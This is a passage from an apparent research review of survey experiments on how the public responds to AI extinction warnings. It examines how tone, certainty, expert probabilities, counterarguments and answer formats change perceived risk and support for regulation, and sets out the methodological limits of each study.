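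Other studies used a single level of certainty. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* includes an argument that experts give extinction a chance such as 5 percent, but has no matching version that calls it certain. Comparing separate studies doesn't isolate the effect of certainty either. Kestin and Soares report that after the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70 percent. The hedged "Doomsday" packet that Hou and colleagues used made readers less positive about AI's effect on society but barely changed their views on who is responsible for it. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk, a conversation and a question session, while Hou and colleagues' participants read a packet and answered different questions. Any of these differences could matter more than the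 certainty of the message.

### The Oxford experiment on fear and hope

The nearest substitute for a direct test is an experiment that Johanna Roniger ran for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI risk. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Roniger wrote all three to keep them comparable.

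According to Roniger, all three articles said that future systems "may become so powerful that they could lead to catastrophic outcomes", either through misuse or by getting out of control. The messages were therefore all hedged, and they differed mainly in tone. Readers may still have inferred different likelihoods. An article about promising safety work suggests that somebody may prevent the catastrophe, which makes it seem less probable even if the article uses the same "could". Nobody can tell how much of the result any such difference explains.

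| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | The fearful article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fearful and hopeful articles |

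Roniger asked people to rate the existential risk from AI from 1, "extremely low", to 7, "extremely high", and to estimate its likelihood within five and ten years. The groups differed in the same way on all of these questions. In the control group, 2 percent chose "extremely high", compared with 9 percent of those who read the fearful article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people against 27, and sampling error alone means the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 11 percentage points. The fearful article also cut the share of "extremely low" answers to a third of the control group's.

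The second change is relevant to the prediction by Trippenbach and colleagues that most people will dismiss stark reminders of death. Readers of the most frightening article were much less likely than the control group to dismiss the risk altogether. But that article's warning was hedged with "could", and a flat statement that everyone will die might still provoke the dismissal they predict.

The regulation question likened the proposed agency to the one that approves drugs and medical devices in the United States. Roniger modelled it on a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, in which an estimated 70 percent of adults favoured such regulation without first reading an article. With so many people already in favour, the articles had limited room to differ in their effect on support. Support was highest after the hopeful article. But with about 300 readers per article, the experiment could easily have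 missed a modest difference, so the result doesn't prove that tone is irrelevant to support for regulation.

A pause was more contested, with 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against in the earlier poll. The fearful article may have had an advantage here because the two policies address different worries. People who hear that safety work is going well can still want an agency to oversee it, but they have less reason to want development stopped while that work continues. Older people and women were also more likely to support the pause.

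### How mediation analysis divides up an effect

Readers found the fearful article less credible, yet it raised perceived risk the most. To explain results like this, Roniger used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate reaction, called a mediator. The mediators here included fear, hope, the article's credibility and the belief that regulation would work.

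The analyst first estimates how much the message changes the mediator, for example how much more afraid people are after the fearful article than after the hopeful one. The next step is to compare people who read the same article and estimate how much higher perceived risk is for each extra point of fear. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect, the part that supposedly works through fear. Whatever remains of the total is called the direct effect:

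total effect = (change in mediator × change in outcome per point of mediator) + direct effect

When there are several mediators, the analyst calculates a product for each one while holding the others constant, and the products can have opposite signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fearful article makes readers 1.5 points more afraid than the hopeful one does, and that each point of fear goes with 0.5 points more perceived risk. The route through fear adds 0.75 points. If readers also find the fearful article 0.5 points less credible, and each point of credibility goes with 0.3 points more perceived risk, the route through credibility subtracts 0.15 points. Together the two routes add 0.6 points, but they would have added 0.75 if readers had found both articles equally credible.

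Roniger found this pattern for perceived risk, with fear as the main route and lower credibility offsetting part of its effect. Readers who felt more fear also tended to support regulation more. But readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and had more faith that regulation would work, and that faith seemed to matter even more than fear. These opposing influences could explain why articles with different effects on perceived risk had such similar effects on support for regulation. Readers who felt more fear tended to support the pause more, while those who felt more hope tended to support it less. Both emotions were associated with a stronger intention to read or talk about the subject.

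### Why the analysis does not establish causes

Random assignment makes the first step of a mediation analysis trustworthy, because chance determined who read which article. The second step lacks this safeguard because nobody was randomly assigned to feel afraid or to find an article credible. People who did may have differed from the others before reading.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Half of the readers are worriers, half are calm, and fear has no effect on how they judge risk. After reading the hopeful article, the worriers rate both their fear and the risk at 5, while the calm readers rate their fear at 1 and the risk at 3. The fearful article raises everyone's fear by one point. Independently of that fear, its arguments raise everyone's estimate of the risk by half a point.

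Among people who read the same article, a 4-point difference in fear now goes with a 2-point difference in perceived risk, or 0.5 per point. The analyst multiplies this by the one-point rise in fear and gets 0.5, which is the article's whole effect. The analyst would then conclude that the article raised perceived risk entirely by raising fear, even though fear had no effect on perceived risk in this example.

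Cause and effect may also run the other way. Some readers may become afraid because the article convinced them that the risk is high, and others may call it unbelievable because they were already sure that AI is harmless. Roniger asked about emotions and opinions after people had read the article, so the answers can't show which came first. The finding that vividness explains the greater effect of stories about identifiable victims also comes from a mediation analysis and has the same weakness. To show that credibility itself matters, a researcher would have to change it directly, perhaps by attributing the same article to a respected scientist for one group and to an unknown blogger for another.

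### The trade-off between concern and credibility

Whatever the mechanism, the fearful article caused more concern even though it was less believable. Whether a warning phrased as certain would also cause more concern depends on two quantities that nobody has measured for AI warnings: how much credibility falls when "could" becomes "will", and how much each lost point of credibility reduces concern. In the invented example above, the route through fear added 0.75 points of perceived risk and each lost point of credibility removed 0.3, so credibility would have to fall by 2.5 points on a seven-point scale to cancel the gain. If each lost point removed 0.75 instead, a one-point fall would be enough. Replacing "could" with "will" might also add little fear, since readers of the hedged version have already pictured the same catastrophe.

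A single survey probably understates the harm from lost credibility. A campaign group has to address the same people again a month later, even if they have stopped believing it, while an article written for an experiment is not part of a continuing campaign. Communicators also don't always want more concern, and Roniger advises them to decide first whether they want to raise perceived risk as far as possible or only to a certain level.

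### One article for each tone

A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, asked whether something other than emotion could explain the differences, since there was only one article for each tone. Roniger agreed that there were "most certainly other differences between the articles". The fearful article left out the safety work that the hopeful one described, so the two differed in information as well as tone. One might also have had a better example or a clearer explanation. Only a test with several articles for each tone could show whether the result was due to fear in general or to one particular article.

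Roniger had hoped to deal with this by asking readers which emotions they felt and using the answers in the analysis. The answers can show whether the fearful article frightened people, but they have the same problem as any other mediator, because two readers of the same article who differ in fear probably differ in other ways too.

Roniger also admits to testing too many things without robust hypotheses and to making a bit of a mess of the statistics. The study was a first attempt at this kind of research, with one summer to write it up. When a researcher runs many tests, some will look significant by chance, and correcting for this can change the conclusions. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. One of their results, that existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe on a ten-point scale, had a p-value of 0.04 before the correction, just under the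 usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and 0.25 after it.

The rise in perceived risk is the best-supported Oxford finding because it appeared on every question about existential risk, although the same people answered all of them. The evidence for the small increases in people's intention to read and talk about AI is much weaker. Roniger hesitated to draw firm recommendations from the study alone and wanted other researchers to validate it.

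### What has changed since the survey

The questions Roniger borrowed date from 2023, and the survey probably took place that summer or the next. Americans have since heard far more about AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

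Roniger noted that Republicans saw more risk from AI than others did but were less willing to regulate it. The newer figures suggest that Republicans may no longer see more risk than others. A fearful article might now add less to liberals' concern, since more of them are already worried.

Pretreatment is also a bigger problem now, because the online panic that Axios described in September 2026 introduced millions of people to researchers' estimates of the odds of extinction. A message that presents catastrophe as certain might now look exaggerated beside those estimates, or a warning of a "10 percent" chance might no longer shock people.

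On the other hand, stories of AI escaping control may be easier to believe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that the AI executives' warnings in its first dial-test script were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The story that replaced them, about an escaped AI model, had "a sizable persuasive effect". Readers of the Oxford articles had no such incident in mind when judging whether the fearful article was credible.

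## What happens when a warning includes a number, an expert view or a counterargument?

Many campaigners who hedge a warning also quote an expert's probability, and some writers list objections as well. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested both practices in four small polls of Americans for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Neither seemed to help. The argument that cited experts' odds ranked last among those tested, and when the polls included counterarguments under each warning, most people who changed their estimate of the danger lowered it.

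### The AI Impacts polls

Grace and Young had written up ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and were curious whether the ones they found weakest would also fail with the public. They surveyed about 570 people, 500 of them in the main poll. Grace told a reader of the AI Impacts blog that the respondents came from Positly, a service that recruits people for online studies, and that as far as she recalled the only requirement was being in America. Each respondent went through the same steps:

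1. They estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to make humanity extinct or leave it "substantially disempowered".
2. They read one of the ten arguments or a control argument.
3. They said whether they understood it, what they thought of it and how compelling they found it, from 1 to 5.
4. They estimated the likelihood again and could add further thoughts.

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* sets out the arguments, mostly as chains of two to four short claims. One is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, that AI will in effect be a species with superior abilities, and that AI will therefore dominate humans. The control argument had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially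 to music production.

In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20 percent of the 500 respondents (about 100 people) raised their estimate, 15 percent (about 75) lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer twice. If rises and falls were equally likely, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. Some people change an answer merely because they are asked twice, so to get a treatment effect, Grace and Young would have to subtract the average change among people who read about music.

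Every argument's average compellingness rating fell between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the argument about music ranked third highest. Grace called this a blow to the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise. That may be too gloomy, because a respondent could sensibly rate it as a good argument that AI will make music. The same argument ranked third lowest at raising estimates, which is roughly where an irrelevant text should be, but two real arguments ranked even lower. Some individual answers are also hard to make sense of. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

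Three arguments raised estimates most: that AI could give some people the power to impose futures others would hate, that it could speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, and that events could move too fast for humans to control. Arguments about AI as a hostile agent or a rival species came next. This order fits the Quinnipiac result that more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. But if the eleven groups were about equal in size, each had only about 45 readers. Perhaps nine in each group raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so a few people could reorder the ranking.

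### Why the argument from expert opinion did worst

The expert argument is that AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists are best placed to judge the risk, and that they frequently put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment. It came last, which Grace found interesting because people constantly use it in public to justify their concern.

The respondents' starting estimates were well above 5 percent, with an average of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guessed that people first state a higher probability than they believe, then shift towards the experts' number. The commenter doubted the starting estimates because the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

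Psychologists use the word anchoring for the pull that a number exerts on a person's next estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. Here the number was relevant, so some respondents may simply have deferred to people who know more. The same formula describes either reaction:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × figure in the warning

The weight *w* is how far the listener moves, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The table below uses an invented weight of 0.2. Its lower two rows start from the median and the average in the AI Impacts polls.

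| Starting estimate | After hearing "5%" | After hearing "10%" | After hearing "20%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 11% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 24% | 20.2% | 21.2% | 23.2% |

An expert estimate of 5 percent raises the estimates of listeners who start below it and lowers those of listeners who start above it. The drop is larger for listeners who trust the experts more. Someone who starts at 24 percent and moves halfway to the experts' figure ends at 14.5 percent. By the same arithmetic, even Hinton's upper figure of 20 percent would slightly reduce the group's average, although it would raise the median respondent's estimate. A campaigner who quotes a modest probability to sound credible may therefore reassure people who were already worried.

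This remains a commenter's hypothesis, and there are others. In the online discussion of the same ten arguments, one reader was surprised that expert opinion was the least compelling there too. Another replied that AI experts had a poor forecasting record and gave very different answers when a survey's wording changed slightly. People who distrust experts for these reasons probably wouldn't change their estimates, so the argument could come last because the others raised estimates. It could also have come last by chance, since so few people read each argument.

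Grace's post also does not specify which wording respondents saw. An August 2024 snapshot of AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the experts' figure as "0.4% to 5%", a lower range that would have pulled estimates down further. Respondents were also estimating the chance of catastrophe *if* humanity develops very advanced AI. The experts' 5 percent has no such condition in the argument, so the same experts might have given a higher answer to the respondents' question.

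Grace and Young published their data, so somebody could test the anchoring hypothesis. If it is right, readers of the expert argument moved their answers toward 5 percent, whether they started above or below it. The analyst would have to compare them with readers of the music argument, because unusually high or low answers tend to move toward the average when people answer again.

A campaigner who cites a low figure may also make a weaker claim than intended. One reader of the AI Impacts list complained that it did not separate the claim that extinction is possible from the claim that it is likely, and noted that an argument citing 5 percent "clearly isn't trying to argue that it's likely". The distinction mattered to this reader because an unlikely threat would be worth working on, while a near certainty would call for drastic measures.

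### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

The AI Impacts respondents gave their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range. Those given buttons had substantially lower starting estimates. Young attributes this to the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%", which brought low probabilities to mind and made them seem socially acceptable. If so, the answer options affected estimates in much the same way as the experts' 5 percent, before respondents had read any argument.

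The answer format also affected how often people changed their answers. People with sliders moved much more, both up and down, which Grace attributes to the difficulty of hitting the same number again without remembering it. A slider can therefore make an argument look influential when people have only failed to reproduce their earlier answer. Grace was more surprised that people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed. One button covered everything from 5 to 25 percent, so a respondent whose estimate doubled from 10 to 20 percent would have had no reason to click a different one.

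To average the answers, Grace converted each range into a single number close to its geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of its two limits. This is about 2 for the range of 1 to 5 percent and about 11 for 5 to 25 percent. A respondent who went from 4 to 6 percent would therefore move up a range and count as a rise of about 9 points. The average rise was 1.3 points, so a handful of such respondents would matter to the result.

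The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed chose from very different options. The lowest was "under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible", and four of the seven ranges lay above 40 percent. If Young is right that a list of options suggests which answers are normal, this list made high estimates look normal. This may partly explain why the audience's median was about 50 percent before the talk, though who chose to attend probably mattered more.

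The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, found the most extreme effect of number format. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 2 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then completed the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have led people to give lower answers, so the follow-up does not show how much of the drop came from the format alone.

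All this makes the comparison between the experts' 5 percent and the public's 24 percent less meaningful than it looks. Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey found nearly the same public average, but it also asked for percentages. In their write-up of that survey, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Elsey and Moss (2023) warned that people who answer in percentages may not grasp what the numbers imply.

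### Counterarguments beside a warning

In the first AI Impacts round, each argument came with counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. If raising and lowering were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about one time in 80. Many of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling, which at first baffled Grace and Young. They left the counterarguments out of the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall.

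The seven people who moved up were 17.5 percent of the first round, close to the 20 percent in the main poll, but 52.5 percent moved down, compared with 15 percent in the main poll. If the counterarguments caused this difference, they barely reduced the share of people the warnings persuaded and mainly affected people who would otherwise not have moved. But Grace and Young compared successive rounds, the first with only 40 people, rather than randomly assigning who saw counterarguments. Any difference between the rounds in how people entered their answers could also have changed how often they moved.

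The layout of the AI Impacts list favoured the objections. For example, the argument that AI will be like a superior species is followed by three counterarguments and no replies. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and yet have not clearly dominated them. A reader who sees the objections last may well end up less worried than before. A commenter suggested answering each counterargument, hoping to cancel what they called the "mere existence of a counterargument" effect.

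The Harvard event came close to that arrangement. In a conversation of about 35 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, including that language models may be better able to understand human goals because they learn from human writing. Afterwards, 33 percent of the 89 people who completed both surveys chose a higher range and 7 percent chose a lower one. The live replies, the 13-minute talk that came first, or a wish to please a speaker in the room may explain this result. Of the ten people who described themselves as experts, two chose a lower range and none chose a higher one. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but acknowledge that ten people are too few to be sure.

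Opposing views seem to matter less when the question is about policy. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause on some AI development, after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one but not that anyone disagreed. YouGov then tested three versions of the question in another poll. Support was 58 percent when the question didn't mention the leaders, 61 percent when it mentioned their letter, and 60 percent when it also included a short statement of opposition.

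Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked a more balanced question, which referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and added the view of others who disagreed. Support was 51 percent, which the pollsters thought their more neutral framing might explain. However, a fifth of their respondents chose a neutral answer, and some of them might have backed the pause if they had felt they had to take a side. Among respondents with a clear view, support was 67 percent, compared with 74 percent in YouGov's version with a statement of opposition.

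A short statement of opposition requires little thought from the reader, whereas the counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll directly disputed the claim whose probability people were estimating. Opponents' claims must also be believable. In Engagious's dial tests, participants who heard a script from the optimists' side did not believe many of its promises about health.

### Noah Wilson's pilot study

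Wilson's 2025 pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, seems to contradict the AI Impacts result on experts. Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts. One reported experts' views, one explained how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, one compared humanity to an eight-year-old who must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company, and one told a story about gradually losing control of AI. Readers reported whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their views on federal regulation. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less" to 3 for "much more".

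| Text | Average time spent | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' views | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Literal goals | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Eight-year-old analogy | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Loss-of-control story | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The expert text came second on concern even though it also gave a figure of 5 percent. Its wording was stronger, since it said most of the researchers surveyed saw "at least" a 5 percent chance of extinction or another catastrophe, and it listed famous signatories of the call for a pause. More importantly, Wilson never asked for a probability, so readers had not just written down 24 percent and had no higher number of their own to compare with the 5 percent. The same sentence could make someone more concerned and still lower the probability they would give a pollster.

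The expert text came last on support for regulation, but only by 0.04 points, the difference one of its 25 readers would make by choosing the next answer down. Wilson tested whether the texts differed with an analysis of variance, which compares the gaps between group averages with the spread of answers inside each group. If all four texts worked equally well, gaps as large as these would appear about 18 percent of the time for concern and 40 percent of the time for regulation. The loss-of-control story may be the best text, but groups this small could show only a large advantage, and its readers also spent over two and a half times as long on the survey as readers of the expert text.

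Wilson reports that 79 percent of participants said they had become more concerned, after about three minutes on average, and concludes that influencing the public is "highly tractable". The 79 percent is not a treatment effect, because everyone read a warning, leaving no control group, and Wilson did not measure their concern beforehand. Participants had to judge for themselves whether the text had changed their concern, and the answer options were skewed towards an increase, since three of the five were degrees of "more concerned" and only one was "less concerned".

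Twenty of the participants were also Wilson's friends and family, who had heard months of talk about AI risk, according to the acknowledgements. They can't account for the result alone, because even if all 20 said they were more concerned, so did 59 of the 80 strangers, or 74 percent. A likelier explanation is that the study relied on people's own reports of whether their concern had grown. When Grace and Young compared people's estimates before and after an argument, only 20 percent had risen. The studies used different texts and measured different things, but a gap of almost 60 points is a reason to distrust people's own accounts of how much a warning has affected them.

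### Expert testimony and explained evidence

*Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (Kim, 2025), a University of Missouri dissertation, compared testimonial evidence, which relies on experts' authority, with demonstrative evidence, which explains how researchers reached their conclusion. The experiment was about climate change, and AI featured only as the supposed author of some of the articles. Because it included no warnings about AI, it doesn't show whether campaigners giving such warnings should cite experts or explain their reasons.

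Its result is still a useful hint. All 1,435 participants except a control group read about the threat of climate change to Miami. Those given evidence with an explanation accepted the message more than those given expert testimony, but they did not support climate policies more. Kim's mediation analysis suggests that explanations work mainly because readers feel less pressure to agree when they can follow the reasoning themselves, though, like Roniger's analysis, it cannot establish causes.

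Readers can also find the distinction hard to see. In Kim's first trial run, readers of the two versions did not differ significantly in their answers when asked what kind of evidence they had read, so Kim rewrote the articles. Evidence about AI would be even harder to explain. Climate scientists can describe how a model turns measurements into a forecast for one city, but a writer explaining how AI might kill everyone has to rely largely on analogies and chains of reasoning, like the arguments that Grace and Young's respondents rated between 2 and 3 out of 5.

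## How far does hearing an extinction warning change what people believe?

A single extinction warning usually makes people rate the danger from AI a little higher. The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi, whose three survey experiments compared readers of alarming headlines with a control group that saw none. Most other researchers questioned the same people before and after a warning, and their results are often more striking but harder to interpret.

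### The effect of five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants judged whether AI could cause various problems, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

In February, people who had read the existential headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference would be the same if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move. In June, the difference was 0.25 points.

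The table lists the effects the article reports for the existential headlines. The intervals are approximations calculated from the unadjusted p-values. Where a p-value rounds to 0.00, the table gives the widest interval consistent with that rounding. Only the adjusted p-values account for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
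|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | below 0.005 |
| Existential risks, capability | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | below 0.005 |
| Immediate risks, capability | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
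| Immediate risks, capability | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

Only three of these effects remain significant at the usual 0.05 level after the adjustment. All three come from the five-point capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi suspected of mixing likelihood with severity. The article charts how likely each group thought existential harm was, but gives no estimate of the headlines' effect on those answers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that such headlines make AI seem more dangerous, but weaker evidence that they make people think a catastrophe is more likely.

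The effect on policy views is even less clear. In the earlier studies, the researchers also asked about a petition for responsible AI development and, from May, about support for AI governance, but the article focuses on perceived risks and omits those results.

Longer texts can change some beliefs and have no clear effect on others. Hou and colleagues compared the answers of 97 people before and after they read the "Doomsday" packet, using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change in answers than no change. Readers came to see AI's overall effect on society less positively (a factor of about 147,000) and lost confidence in safety testing (a factor of 37). But the result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is much closer to the subject of extinction warnings. To avoid repetition, the researchers used different statements about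 loss of control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change.

### Do doom warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics object to extinction warnings even if the warnings persuade people. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told PopSci (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*) that talk of hypothetical dangers distracts the public and regulators from existing harms such as exploited labour and stolen data. The bioethicist Jecker (2024) argues that existential risk grabs headlines and so draws attention away from who gains and who loses from AI.

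Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses, as it should if people can only worry about so much at once. Most of their results contradict this prediction. In February the existential headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because bad news about a technology makes all its dangers easier to believe.

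The exception is the May result, in which readers of the existential headlines expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points. The larger June study found a slight rise instead. A simple average of the two results is about −0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.05, so a small distraction effect on this measure remains possible.

In June, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than long-term ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about equal impact. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

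People who rate each danger on its own scale don't have to choose between them. Someone can give both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks in the earlier studies, which would show more directly whether one worry displaces another, but the article relies on the separate ratings. Each participant read headlines on only one theme, so the experiments couldn't show what happens when extinction stories displace other AI stories in the news.

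Many critics are more worried about institutions than about ordinary readers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with 1950s cigarette makers. Kayser-Bril argues that tobacco executives responded to evidence against their product by calling for more research, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future dangers. Finding that readers still care about biased algorithms after seeing five headlines is not evidence against that argument. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise concludes that the Zurich experiments leave open what happens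 to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional argument into two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk produces effects such as more hype and investment, and the second is that these effects distract from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and could also have caused the fears about extinction. More investment doesn't have to mean less work on present harms, and rules aimed at those harms might also reduce the risk of extinction. However, the paper acknowledges that executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead. To settle the matter, researchers would need to follow grants, bills and news coverage over time.

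### The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory began testing extinction warnings in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, when few people had encountered such warnings. Alexia Georgiadis carried out this first study with 500 American and Dutch adults, and Otto (2023) describes it in *Paper Summary*. Each of ten groups of 50 read or watched a different media item. The items ranged from a *Washington Post* opinion piece on the worst-case scenario to a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie called "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E". Seven were in English and three came from Dutch newspapers.

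Before and after seeing the item, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the percentage chance that AI would do so. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The share of participants who added AI to their list or moved it higher averaged 40 percent and ranged from 26 to 64 percent depending on the item. Videos worked significantly better than articles.

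The 40 percent exaggerates the effect, because Georgiadis counted every rise as greater awareness and every fall as no effect. People who answer a question twice often give different answers for no particular reason, and under this rule the upward half of that noise counts as greater awareness. By the same rule, 20 percent of respondents in the main AI Impacts poll would count as more aware, even though 15 percent lowered their estimates. The rise of 6.8 points in the average estimate is more trustworthy, since falls offset rises in an average. But there was no control group, so nobody knows how much the average would have moved among people who had watched something else.

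The study is also a poor guide to which warnings work. One reader of Otto's summary attributed the strong result for a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking to the physicist's reputation. Another pointed out that most of the clip is an interview with the author James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. Fifty people per item is too small a sample to settle this, particularly when the items also differ in speaker, length, outlet and argument.

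A follow-up in April 2023 tested seven more items on Americans and added questions about policy. Beforehand, 24 percent of participants said AI companies should pause training systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Afterwards 39 percent did, according to the Existential Risk Observatory. Support for a government-imposed pause rose from 22 to 35 percent. These are large changes. Respondents could also answer "maybe", so the initial figures are lower than in polls that asked people to take a side.

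Support for a pause was highest after interviews on CNN and CNBC in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued for one. These viewers heard a recommendation to pause as well as a description of the danger, and either could have changed their minds. Support fell in one of the Fox News groups.

The people in these surveys were Prolific users. Peter Wildeford, who commented on both studies, warned that the site's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Each person served as their own comparison, so this skew matters less for judging whether the warnings changed anyone's answers than for judging whether the wider public would react the same way.

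### An hour with a near-categorical message

The clearest test of a near-categorical warning was at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when about 180 people came to hear Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's thesis is conditional, but Kestin and Soares told the audience to assume largely unimpeded AI development, which mostly grants that condition.

Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the median rose from 50 to 70 percent. People chose from ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. The 6.4-point rise in the mean therefore gives a better idea of how much the audience as a whole changed its mind.

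That is a modest response to so strong a claim. Suppose that the audience took the book to be asserting a probability of 97.5 percent, the midpoint of the highest range on offer. Using the formula for how far a listener moves towards a speaker's figure, the average weight they gave it was:

w = (56.9 − 50.5) / (97.5 − 50.5) ≈ 0.14

After about an hour of talk, conversation and questions, the average listener had gone about a seventh of the way from their own estimate to the book's. Most individuals, 61 percent, did not change their answer at all, although some of them may have moved within a range. Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to raise theirs:

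| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. People's estimates before the talk were not significantly related to their familiarity, so the newcomers did not have more room to rise. Random inconsistency is also unlikely to explain their answers, because nine of the 15 people with a little familiarity raised their estimate and none lowered it. That would happen about one time in 500 if rises and falls were equally likely.

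Pretreatment probably explains much of the pattern. People who had already read a great deal about extinction had heard Soares's main points and accepted or rejected them. If so, the effect of such talks will shrink as the arguments become better known. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Listeners who found the talk revealing may have decided they had known little before, and unimpressed listeners may have felt they had heard it all already. That would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and everyone else.

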